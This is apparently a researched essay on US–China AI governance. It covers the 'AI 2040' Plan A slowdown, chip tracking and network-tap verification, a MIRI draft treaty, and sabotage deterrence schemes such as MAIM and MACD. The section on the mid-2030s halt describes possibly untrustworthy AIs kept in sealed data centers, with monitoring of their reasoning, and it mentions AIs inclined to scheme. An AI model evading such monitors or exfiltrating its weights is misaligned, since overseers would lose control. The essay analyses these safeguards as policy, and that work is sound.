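The November rule on renting chips abroad might have the opposite effect if it leads Chinese companies to smuggle chips instead. China may then have less compute, but both governments will find it harder to count than rented chips, which sit in data centers with an owner, a location and a list of customers.

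## A verified slowdown: its terms and how cheating would be detected

In a verified slowdown, countries agree to limit AI development, and each can check that the others comply. The United States could then slow down without guessing whether China would do the same. Plan A, the deal recommended in *AI 2040*, has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat whenever it can.

### Plan A from 2029 to 2040

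In the scenario, the United States has passed only modest AI laws by the time a new president takes office in 2029. The president proposes joint rules to China, and China accepts. Astral Codex Ten explains that the AI Futures Project assumed a wise American government but tried to make every other country act in its own interest. China in the scenario also worries about the speed of AI and the disruption it causes, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would suit it.

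Under the first agreement, each country declares its AI chips and temporarily stops training new models, although companies can keep serving customers with the models they have. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post about the plan, describes this as a crude, rushed deal that governments then develop into something more durable.

The two governments also take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers. Auditors from both countries work at these sites, perhaps with others from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that there would be two kinds of data center. Inference centers run finished models for customers, whose conversations stay private. At training centers, companies develop new models and publish everything they do, including each model's design and how it was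 trained. They keep the weights secret, though, because a covert project could use them and because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

The AI Futures Project calls this total research transparency. It would let outside experts see whether a company was following the rules, so the public would not have to rely on a small regulator that might lack expertise or come under the companies' influence. Safety researchers could trace a model's misbehavior back to its training. Companies would also find it harder to give their chatbots a hidden agenda, such as helping a favored candidate win an election. Because every company could copy the best methods, no single project or country would get far ahead.

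In the early 2030s, companies resume training under a capability ceiling, which the United States and China raise at the same rate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others still build the models and sell access to them worldwide. Each government regulates its own companies. Other countries follow the rules in return for access to the models, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth.

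In the mid-2030s, both countries stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities when AI is about as good as the top human experts in every field. Life still changes very quickly. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, the economy grows about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Governments limit growth to one doubling a year and pay every citizen a dividend.

During the halt, huge numbers of AIs work on alignment. Because these AIs might not be trustworthy, people keep them in sealed data centers with outside connections so slow that copying out the weights would take decades. Guards search for storage devices on everyone who enters or leaves. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior and report it to human monitors, who can also read the AIs' reasoning. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that none of this would contain a superintelligence,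 which is why the halt has to come before one is built.

If alignment is still unsolved, the halt can continue. In the story, researchers solve it by about 2040. Governments then give aligned AIs the final say over a few things that could end civilization, such as nuclear weapons, while people keep making policy. The AIs start building superintelligence soon afterward. Astral Codex Ten says this timing is only for the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long.

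Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

### Who decides what companies may train

Plan A has detailed rules for finding and watching chips, but no procedure for settling disagreements between governments about what companies may do with them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, calls this a large gap and cites an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job. This would be very valuable, but regulators judge a model's safety by studying it before release, and a model that keeps learning could change afterward. Chinese regulators want to allow the method and American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain with, threaten and yell at each other until both countries agree to a ban.

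The essay argues that international agreements are supposed to replace such contests with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does. It also argues that the United States and China are unlikely to agree on a procedure, since neither would want other countries to cast the deciding vote. If bargaining fails, the plan's last resort is for one country to destroy the other's new compute and lose its own in return, and a government would want to know what happens before that point.

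The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. It thinks case-by-case bargaining with full information would still be a significant improvement on the present situation. That may be true, but the reply does not address the essay's other point, that governments may refuse to sign a deal with so few rules.

A simple rule would ban any new training method until both countries approve it. Continual learning would then stay banned without a crisis. But either country could withhold its approval to win concessions on something else, and a long deadlock would turn the rising ceiling into a permanent halt.

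### Why not go faster, or stop altogether?

The AI Futures Project rejects a faster pace because it thinks people would lose control. In a fast intelligence explosion, each AI designs and aligns the next one, so people can trust the last AI only if every earlier one was trustworthy. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this chain fails at the first step, because current AIs are not aligned. He told 80,000 Hours that even a decade would probably be too short for humans alone to solve alignment, but that a billion honest, human-level AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people could plausibly do it in a few years. Plan A therefore calls for reaching human-level AI reasonably soon and then stopping.

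Plan S, a full shutdown, would avoid the danger of training those AIs. But the AI Futures Project expects that even a well-implemented version could collapse within a decade or so, restarting the race. Astral Codex Ten compares it with earlier arms control agreements, noting that the START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before breaking down, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

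Waiting has other drawbacks too. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous AI that now takes a giant data center to train might one day need only the hardware of a university lab, and at that point nobody could verify a deal. A hidden project would also have more time to succeed, and the world would have to face pandemics and the risk of nuclear war without help from better AI.

One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, suggests preparing for a collapse of the deal by destroying a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. If the deal then broke down, countries would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, which would give them time to negotiate another. The commenter also thinks factories and machines are easier to control than ideas.

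The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main concern was a hidden project with about 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, that project would gain little because it would compete with a world full of advanced AI, but after a shutdown it might be the only advanced AI project in the world.

The commenter replied that a hidden superintelligence would still need factories, robots and more chips to take over, and that other countries would notice if someone built them in a world that had none. Under Plan A, the cheater could try to seize existing robots and data centers. Dismantling the industry thus answers the AI Futures Project's main objection to Plan S, but persuading governments to accept it would be much harder.

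The choice also depends on how useful human-level AIs would be for alignment. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects people working with such AIs to settle on wrong answers and proceed. He prefers Plan S, but thinks Plan A might produce warnings that alarm leaders enough to switch to Plan S. Another critic would use a long halt to make people more intelligent through genetic engineering, so that they could solve alignment themselves. Kokotajlo replied that doing this for most of the population would take at least 40 years, longer than he expects a halt to last.

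### A draft treaty for a halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI had already drafted a treaty close to Plan S. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop dangerous advances until development could continue safely, but people could keep using today's AI.

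The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations in total and requires monitoring of runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. A thousand H100s working at 40% of their rated speed would reach the upper limit in about a month, so the ban covers runs far smaller than those of today's leading companies.

Countries would also have to track AI chips and put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. At the same 40% utilization, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so someone could keep a few chips at home but couldn't break the main limit quickly.

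A fixed compute limit becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after ten years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what now takes about 10<sup>27</sup>. The treaty therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

This is a major difference from Plan A, which lets most research continue but requires companies to publish it. Plan A also raises its ceiling over time, while the treaty holds development back. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspections could expose sensitive information, but they still consider it safer than a race.

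### Finding the chips

Both agreements depend on knowing where the chips are. New chips are easier to track because few companies can design or make them. The two governments could order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and could place auditors in the factories. Export controls already restrict some sales, but they do not give China a role in checking American sales.

To account for existing chips, inspectors would start with the giant data centers, which are hard to hide because some use as much electricity as a power plant produces. They would then follow sales records from the manufacturer to each chip's final location. If a company had received 10,000 chips according to sales records but its declared sites held only 9,000, inspectors would ask where the other 1,000 were.

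According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. In *AI 2040*, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If China has 8% of them, or 16 million, the 1.5% that inspectors fail to locate would be 240,000 H100-equivalents.

Evidence from smuggling suggests that inspectors may not find so many chips. Epoch AI's range for the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, about 8% of the compute China would have in 2029. Many of the smuggled chips may have stopped working by then, and inspectors under a deal could narrow the range by demanding records and visiting sites. But they would need help from the Chinese government, which the United States would suspect of hiding chips.

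### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data center, they must check that it is doing only permitted work. The simplest method is to make training impractical. Kokotajlo suggests limiting the bandwidth between chips, which would make training extremely inefficient but still let the data center serve customers.

This would not stop everything, because a data center serving customers could still produce the many attempts at hard problems that companies use in post-training. The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* predicts that checking only the total operations in a training run, or the share of compute used for training, would not stop covert development. Inspectors would need to know which calculations the chips had performed.

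One way to find out is to install network taps, which copy the data passing between machines. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* works roughly like this:

1. Taps record the data, and a simple device computes a short fingerprint of each record. Anyone who altered the record later would change its fingerprint.
2. Inspectors choose some of the records at random.
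3. A computer with no outside connection repeats the calculations in those records and compares the results.
4. Inspectors learn whether the results match, but the data itself stays inside.

Records from taps on a data center's cables can show whether it is running only approved models. Inspectors need to check only a small sample. If 1% of the records came from forbidden work and inspectors checked 500 at random, they would have less than a 1% chance of missing all of it. The method fails if some chips communicate over an untapped cable, so inspectors also have to examine the building.

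The inspecting country has to trust the computer that repeats the calculations, while the host has to be sure that this computer cannot send out the host's secrets. The two countries would therefore not need to agree on a chip that both trust. A future version might use zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation followed the rules without revealing its contents. For now, such proofs take far too much computing power for large models.

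*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists several unsolved problems. An optical tap diverts some of the light in a fiber, so the remaining signal may need amplification. Manufacturers would also have to produce many taps that can handle very heavy traffic, and nobody knows yet whether they could do so in time. The note recommends starting with a demonstration in a data center used only to serve customers.

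Inspectors can also use methods that do not depend on taps:

| Method | What it could reveal | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Missing chips | Sales records and export licenses, but smugglers evade them |
| Inspections | Undeclared equipment or connections | Experience from arms control, but no AI agreement that gives inspectors access |
| Security features on chips | What a chip is running | Some versions are common, but a rival would have to rule out hidden backdoors |
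| Network taps | Which calculations the chips performed | Designs that need pilots and mass production |
| Power sensors | Activity that does not match the records | Sensors, but no tested system for verifying a treaty |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and false records | Some legal protection, but little for people who expose their own government |

Using several methods at once makes cheating much harder. A government that hides a data center has to falsify sales records, conceal the power supply and keep every builder and engineer quiet. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of detecting the site, the chance of all three missing it would be only 12.5%. But the checks may not be independent, since a government that can intimidate whistleblowers may also be able to falsify records.

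According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology for data centers should take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. If these estimates are right, cost is not the main obstacle. But a president who wanted a deal in 2029 would need companies and governments to start the work by about 2027.

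### How long a hidden project would need

The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid 1.5% of its compute, it would need more than a decade to turn that compute into a decisive strategic advantage. The main reason is that a small project progresses slowly. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that a project with a tenth as much compute progresses about a third as fast.

This could add up to more than ten years. Suppose the leading US project has 15 to 20% of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents and uses half of its share, or 15 to 20 million, for research. That is at least 60 times as many as a hidden project with 240,000. By Kokotajlo's rule, the hidden project would be seven or eight times slower. If the US project would have needed 18 months to reach superintelligence without the deal, the hidden one would need 11 or 12 years.

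The result depends heavily on how much compute China hides:

| Hidden compute, in H100-equivalents | Share of China's compute | How many times slower than the US project | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 1.5% | 7–8 | 11–12 |
| 500,000 | 3% | 5–6 | 8–9 |
| 1.3 million | 8% | 3–4 | About 5 |

*AI 2040* includes a branch in which China cheats with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The last row uses the difference between the high and low ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggling. In both cases, the hidden project would finish before 2040.

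This calculation is far simpler than the AI Futures Project's own model, and it leaves out several things that would slow the hidden project. The US project would have kept adding chips, while the hidden one could hardly replace those that broke. One commenter on the announcement believes AI chips mostly fail after about five years. Secrecy would also make it harder to hire researchers.

A hidden superintelligence would not necessarily be decisive, since other countries would have vast numbers of human-level AIs and far more compute for their defense. Inspectors would also have years to find the covert project. In the scenario, lie detectors and better monitoring make the United States and China very confident by 2040 that no such project exists. The AI Futures Project thinks the two countries would probably find a project of this size even without those inventions, but it is less sure.

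### Cheaper algorithms

Better algorithms would help a hidden project more than anything else. A new method that needed only a tenth as much compute would have the same effect as ten times as many chips. By Kokotajlo's rule, the hidden project would then need about 4 years instead of 11 or 12. Under Plan A, companies have to publish their methods, so the project could read about the new one as soon as it came out.

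The AI Futures Project proposes getting most progress from more compute, which a hidden project cannot copy. Regulators would also steer companies toward improvements that spread slowly, such as large collections of training tasks or software designed for particular chips, and away from new model designs that anyone could use. Publication should also slow research a little, because a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals will get for free.

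That last effect may be weak, since researchers like to publish and still gain something from being first. Dean, who co-wrote the plan, conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would have to depend mostly on regulators rather than transparency.

One commenter doubts that regulators could control algorithmic progress, and thinks that regulation of this kind would slow it by a factor of two at most. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter, but the American regulator has only 200 employees and many other complaints to deal with. By the time it investigates, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that AIs trained this way may be more inclined to scheme, and the president has to persuade the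 whole world to stop using the method.

Another critic would ban researchers from sharing important discoveries and give security clearances to the few people allowed to see them. The AI Futures Project replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, though it is open to stricter rules if governments have the will to impose them. Secrecy would also leave both governments tempted to cheat, because if officials from both countries sat in every lab, both governments would learn of a very efficient algorithm and each could run it in secret.

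This is probably the plan's hardest assumption to verify, because inspectors can count chips but cannot tell whether a researcher has had an idea that makes each chip ten times as useful.

### What governments could see

A system that lets inspectors check every calculation might also let governments read what people say to AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the taps would give governments physical access to customers' requests as readable text. In the scenario, nearly all business, engineering and politics depend on AI, so this would expose almost everything.

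Plan A promises that some AI services will not keep customers' data. But according to the essay, the full promise covers only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while another 100 million have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. Up to 100 billion have none, so only about one part in a million of the allowed compute would be fully private. People could not avoid the monitored data centers by running an advanced model at home, because the plan bans new open-weight models at the frontier.

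Kokotajlo told Lawfare that customers would face no more surveillance than they do today. The sealed computers in the network-tap design could help keep that promise, since only the result of each check would leave them. They would protect customers well against foreign inspectors, but much less against the government that controls the building.

In its reply to the essay, the AI Futures Project argued that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, because fewer companies control AI and the public knows less about it. It also said that Plan A would still work with far more private compute and no ban on open-weight models. If so, negotiators could include both changes from the start. Another commenter doubts that this would last, because any government able to carry out Plan A could also carry out a version without the privacy.

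Mowshowitz reports a broader objection from the writer Ramez Naam, who thinks the plan violates the spirit of the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Naam also thinks the danger from superintelligence is made up. Mowshowitz replies that people who doubt superintelligence is coming should oppose the plan, but those who expect it soon have to compare these restrictions with the alternatives, which may be much worse.

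### Terms that Washington or Beijing might refuse

China may not think it needs a deal. The essay notes that China already leads the United States in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. As a rising power, China might expect to catch up in AI too, or doubt that being a few months behind could be fatal. It would then have little reason to open its data centers to American inspectors.

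The AI Futures Project accepted that this would significantly weaken its argument, but added that if China caught up, the United States would become more interested in a deal. However, both countries have to want the deal at the same time. That seems most likely when the race is close enough that neither expects to win, or when both are more afraid of losing control of AI than of each other.

The two countries may also disagree about who should be ahead under the deal. Some of the critics Mowshowitz quotes expect China to reject any terms that lock in American superiority, and one expects the United States to insist on keeping its lead. Plan A's shared research and common ceiling would let China catch up, which would address China's expected objection but require the United States to give up its lead. Mowshowitz admits that there may be no terms both countries would accept, but points out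 that many peace treaties looked impossible until they were signed.

American AI companies would also have a lot to lose, and the AI Futures Project expects the leading ones to oppose the plan strongly. A reader commenting on the project's blog questions whether they would still be private by then. The reader argues that if a president believed superintelligence was near and dangerous enough to need a deal with China, the government would probably take the companies over. Plan A relies on many competing companies to keep power spread out, so a takeover would remove one of its main protections.

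Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, suggests asking people who doubt that superintelligence is near to agree now to consider a slowdown if certain events occur, such as unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic. Both sides could sign, since the doubters expect none of these events and people worried about superintelligence expect several. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor the agreement, because AI developers have already crossed many supposed red lines with almost no hesitation.

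## Threats against a rival's data centers and the risk of war

A country that is losing the race and cannot get an agreement may try to stop the leader by force. In *AI 2027*, American officials ask the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centers, and in the later variant Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American development continues. Some strategists hope such threats will prevent war, because a country has less reason to race if it expects its rivals to wreck its project. Critics think the threats would be too unclear to deter anyone and could start a war by mistake.

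### Why the country that is behind might attack

AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a paper by Amadori and colleagues, models what superpowers would do if no international agreement prevented dangerous AI development. As in *AI 2027*, the leader's advantage keeps growing once AI has automated the main steps of AI research, and it eventually brings overwhelming military power. The race then ends in one of three ways:

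- One superpower gains permanent dominance.
- Developers lose control of a powerful AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power.
- A superpower that expects to lose attacks the leader's AI program and starts a major war.

War is more likely if the follower can follow the leader's progress. If AI progress is easy to predict, or the leader fails to hide its program, the follower will realize that it has one last chance to act. A leader that hides its progress well may become dominant before anyone attacks. But secrecy rules out a verified agreement and does not prevent a loss of control over the AI.

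*AI 2027* includes a deal as one way the race could end. AI Scenarios rules out a deal by assuming that coordination fails, so its model cannot show that war is more likely than a deal.

Whether the follower attacks depends partly on how well it can see the leader's progress. Suppose it values the present balance of power at 100, domination by the leader at 0, and a war that stops the leader at 30. If an attack were certain to work, the follower would do better to attack once it thought the chance of domination was above 70%. If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, and a failed attack were worth 0, the threshold would rise to 85%. A follower with poor information will rarely be that sure. If it waits, it will have better information, but the leader will also have time to protect its data centers.

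According to a RAND study quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the risk of a preventive attack also depends on whether the follower thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. A Chinese government that believed this would have less reason to attack. But the same report urges Washington to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, so the United States could also become the attacker.

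Smaller nuclear powers could also threaten the leader. AI Scenarios considers such threats very unreliable, because these countries could not say exactly what would trigger an attack and could not carry it out in small steps.

### Taiwan

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would disrupt the leader's supply of new chips rather than its data centers. In the model by AI Scenarios, Taiwan is only a supplier that could delay AI programs by refusing to sell, and superpowers build their own supply chains within a few years. Until then, China could cause a similar delay by force. An essay in Lawfare warns that Beijing could consider drastic steps to narrow the gap, since its economic leverage, such as its control of rare earth exports, may weaken over time.

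A blockade would not affect chips that American companies had already installed, so its effect would grow gradually. If American compute were doubling every nine months, losing all new chips for three months would leave the United States with 79% of the compute it had expected, and losing them for nine months would leave it with half. China would therefore have to act well before an intelligence explosion, when it had the least evidence that one was coming.

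China would also lose chips, because TSMC makes the Nvidia chips it buys or smuggles. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The United States would still have TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could produce, so it could keep its advantage in compute if China still relied on foreign chips. But China might use the threat to Taiwan's factories to extract concessions without fighting a full-scale war.

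A war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI and then spread to data centers. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would disrupt a country's bid for AI dominance before it could succeed. They argue that superpowers will behave this way and should strengthen the arrangement.

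In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states can already carry out threats against a rival's data centers. The largest data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily build them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The proposal calls for an escalation ladder, meaning a series of increasingly severe attacks. Delaney gives examples, from the most likely to the least:

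1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers.
2. Sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring criminals to cut a data center's cables.
3. Assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Missile strikes on data centers and their power supply.
5. Nuclear attacks, either on AI infrastructure or high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics over a wide area.

Starting with a minor attack would show the leader that its rival was serious and leave time to negotiate. For stability, Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals should also discuss what would provoke them, tie their threats to concrete security interests, and avoid protecting their data centers so heavily that they appear to be preparing for a race. Rivals should also let each other verify more over time. The original proposal would put data centers in rural areas, where an attack would be less likely to kill civilians. Its supporters hope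 it would delay a dangerous race for some years, until states could move to a more stable arrangement.

Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM will restrain the United States, by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. The first is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China expects this, Delaney puts the chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at 60%. If it carries out such attacks, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

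The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. For every three cases in which sabotage leads to restraint, there would be two in which the countries fight over AI and keep racing. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but the United States would have to be much more likely to back down after an attack for MAIM to be a safe policy.

### Unclear red lines

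The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAD has features MAIM lacks. For instance, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, so the leading country could move toward superintelligence in small steps that each seem too minor to justify a war.

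Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, which a country crosses when a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI without human help. They add that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

The comparison only partly answers the objection. A cyberattack that shuts down the power grid is a single event with obvious victims, but AI already does some of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and its share could grow for years before anyone could agree that humans were no longer helping. A red line at full automation may also leave little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months or years. In *AI 2027* it takes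 several months, which would be enough time for an attack but not for long negotiations.

### Mistakes about a rival's progress

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments cannot observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. They can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms may matter just as much and are harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Governments can also mistake harmless activity for a threat. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington might conclude that it was racing for superintelligence.

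False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 1 in 20 suspicious projects is a real attempt at superintelligence. An intelligence agency that recognized 90% of the real attempts and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless projects would raise about two false alarms for every correct one.

Spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its technology, so monitoring could cause a crisis. If each country expects to be attacked once it gets close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first.

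Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They expect intelligence agencies to spy on foreign AI projects and prepare cyberattacks anyway, so they think it is better for rivals to discuss their limits and accept inspections. This fairly answers anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger. But most of the measures that would prevent mistakes are also part of a verified slowdown, and governments willing to accept them would have much less need to threaten sabotage.

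### Dispersed and hardened data centers

An attack may also fail to stop the project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could hide its data centers, put them underground, spread training over many sites, or rebuild the centers it lost. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these precautions take time and money, so they slow down a country that is racing. A country that kept protecting its project after several warnings would also make its intentions clear.

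Even an attack on unprotected data centers might not delay a country for long. Suppose it destroyed 90% of the country's AI chips, but suppliers kept delivering new ones and the country had somewhere to put them. If the country's compute had been doubling every nine months, its compute would return to the old level in a little over eight months. To cause a longer delay, the attacker would have to keep bombing new data centers or destroy the factories that make the chips, above all TSMC's in Taiwan.

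The victim may also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear policy review, which said a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might lead to a nuclear response. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, so American leaders might dismiss their threats as a bluff.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, which is roughly what it would lose in the attack, so it may decide to keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could at least push the country toward less dangerous methods, such as keeping people involved in AI research. That change would be useful, but claiming that MAIM could bring it about is weaker than claiming that MAIM prevents a bid for dominance.

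Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, Rehman's co-authors on that critique, would rather make the AI industry harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on a Cold War idea and proposes making the industry resilient enough to discourage attacks. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war.

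Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), exposed data centers discourage a race. The policy would also discourage the strictest cybersecurity because rivals need to see inside the data centers, but weaker security would let them steal the model weights. Making data centers resilient reduces the temptation to attack them but leaves the leader free to race, so the follower still fears domination. Resilience can bring stability only if the leader also restrains itself in a way its rival finds credible.

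### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

*AI 2040* also proposes making data centers vulnerable, but as part of an agreement. Under its proposed slowdown, Plan A, the world keeps building AI chips while governments limit what companies may do with them. If the deal collapsed, countries could race much faster than before because they would have far more compute. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the deal will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

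The plan's answer is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), under which the United States and China can each destroy the data centers that the other has built since the deal began. Kokotajlo described two ways to arrange this to 80,000 Hours, and recommends using both:

- Chips stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. American chips need a code from China, and Chinese chips need one from the United States.
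- Each country builds its new data centers in a third country within its rival's reach. In the scenario, American data centers are in Mongolia and Chinese ones are in Canada.

The codes would allow destruction without bloodshed, but one side might find a way around them, whereas a data center's location is harder to fake. If the deal broke down, Chinese troops could move into Mongolia to seize the American data centers, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo thinks such a seizure is less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles hitting data centers in Virginia.

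Each country would keep a reserve that its rival could not destroy, equal to the compute it had before the deal. Using MACD would therefore return both countries to roughly the amount of compute they started with. It would also be very expensive for both, since a country that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own. Kokotajlo considers the expense an advantage because nobody would use MACD over a trade dispute.

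Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo says other countries could take their place, and many would want the investment and influence. He admits that negotiations over who gets the power to destroy what could fail, partly because each host could seize the data centers on its territory.

Friedman also warns that vulnerable data centers could make a crisis worse. Missile submarines help keep the peace because they can survive an attack, so a government that receives a doubtful warning can wait. But a government that expects to lose its data centers within hours has a reason to use them for a last sprint in AI development, or to attack first.

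A country could not save its own data centers by attacking first if its rival could still withhold the codes or send troops. The danger is greatest if one country thinks it can disable its rival's means of destroying data centers. Both sides would then watch for signs of chip tampering and for troops near the data centers, and either could be a false alarm.

### How a pause could make a later race faster

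Forethought, a research organization broadly sympathetic to Plan A, compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. In its analogy, a city stops a fire outside its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study it. If the fire gets in later, it will spread much faster.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. Under Plan A, compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion in 2033 would be about 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and an explosion in 2040 would be about 625 times as fast.

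The result is sensitive to the first estimate. Kokotajlo's rough rule for hidden projects is that a tenth of the compute gives a third of the speed, so ten times the compute would give only three times the speed. The table applies both rules to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Duration if tenfold compute means 5 times the speed | Duration if it means 3 times the speed |
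|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 to 5 days |

Nobody has tested either rule over such a large range, and some steps in AI research may not speed up this much. But even under the slower rule, governments would have only weeks to react in 2033.

Besides the problem of chips, a country that broke the deal could immediately start using every published algorithm that governments had banned as too dangerous. More companies and countries would also have enough compute for an intelligence explosion, so there would be more potential cheaters to monitor.

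How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause extinction, speeding it up could add little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, removing that shortage could create the danger Plan A was meant to prevent.

### Would anyone destroy the data centers?

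MACD can contain this danger only if countries detect cheating and respond within days. Kokotajlo expects fast detection, because companies would publish records of their research as it happened and rivals would read them. Forethought is less confident, because a cheater could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system. The cheater could also secretly disable the codes or prepare troops to defend its data centers, and it could copy its newest model elsewhere before losing those data centers.

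A third AI power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then stop a European project only with China's help.

Forethought worries most that a country able to retaliate would decide not to. Under MAD, the fear of retaliation deters the country that wants to start a nuclear war, but under MACD it deters the country that wants to enforce the deal. If the United States began a forbidden intelligence explosion, China could respond by destroying the American data centers, but it would expect to lose its own, which it would keep if it did nothing.

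Enforcing the deal could also weaken China's position in the race that followed. In Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20%. If each were left with only its reserve, the American advantage would grow from less than twofold to tenfold.

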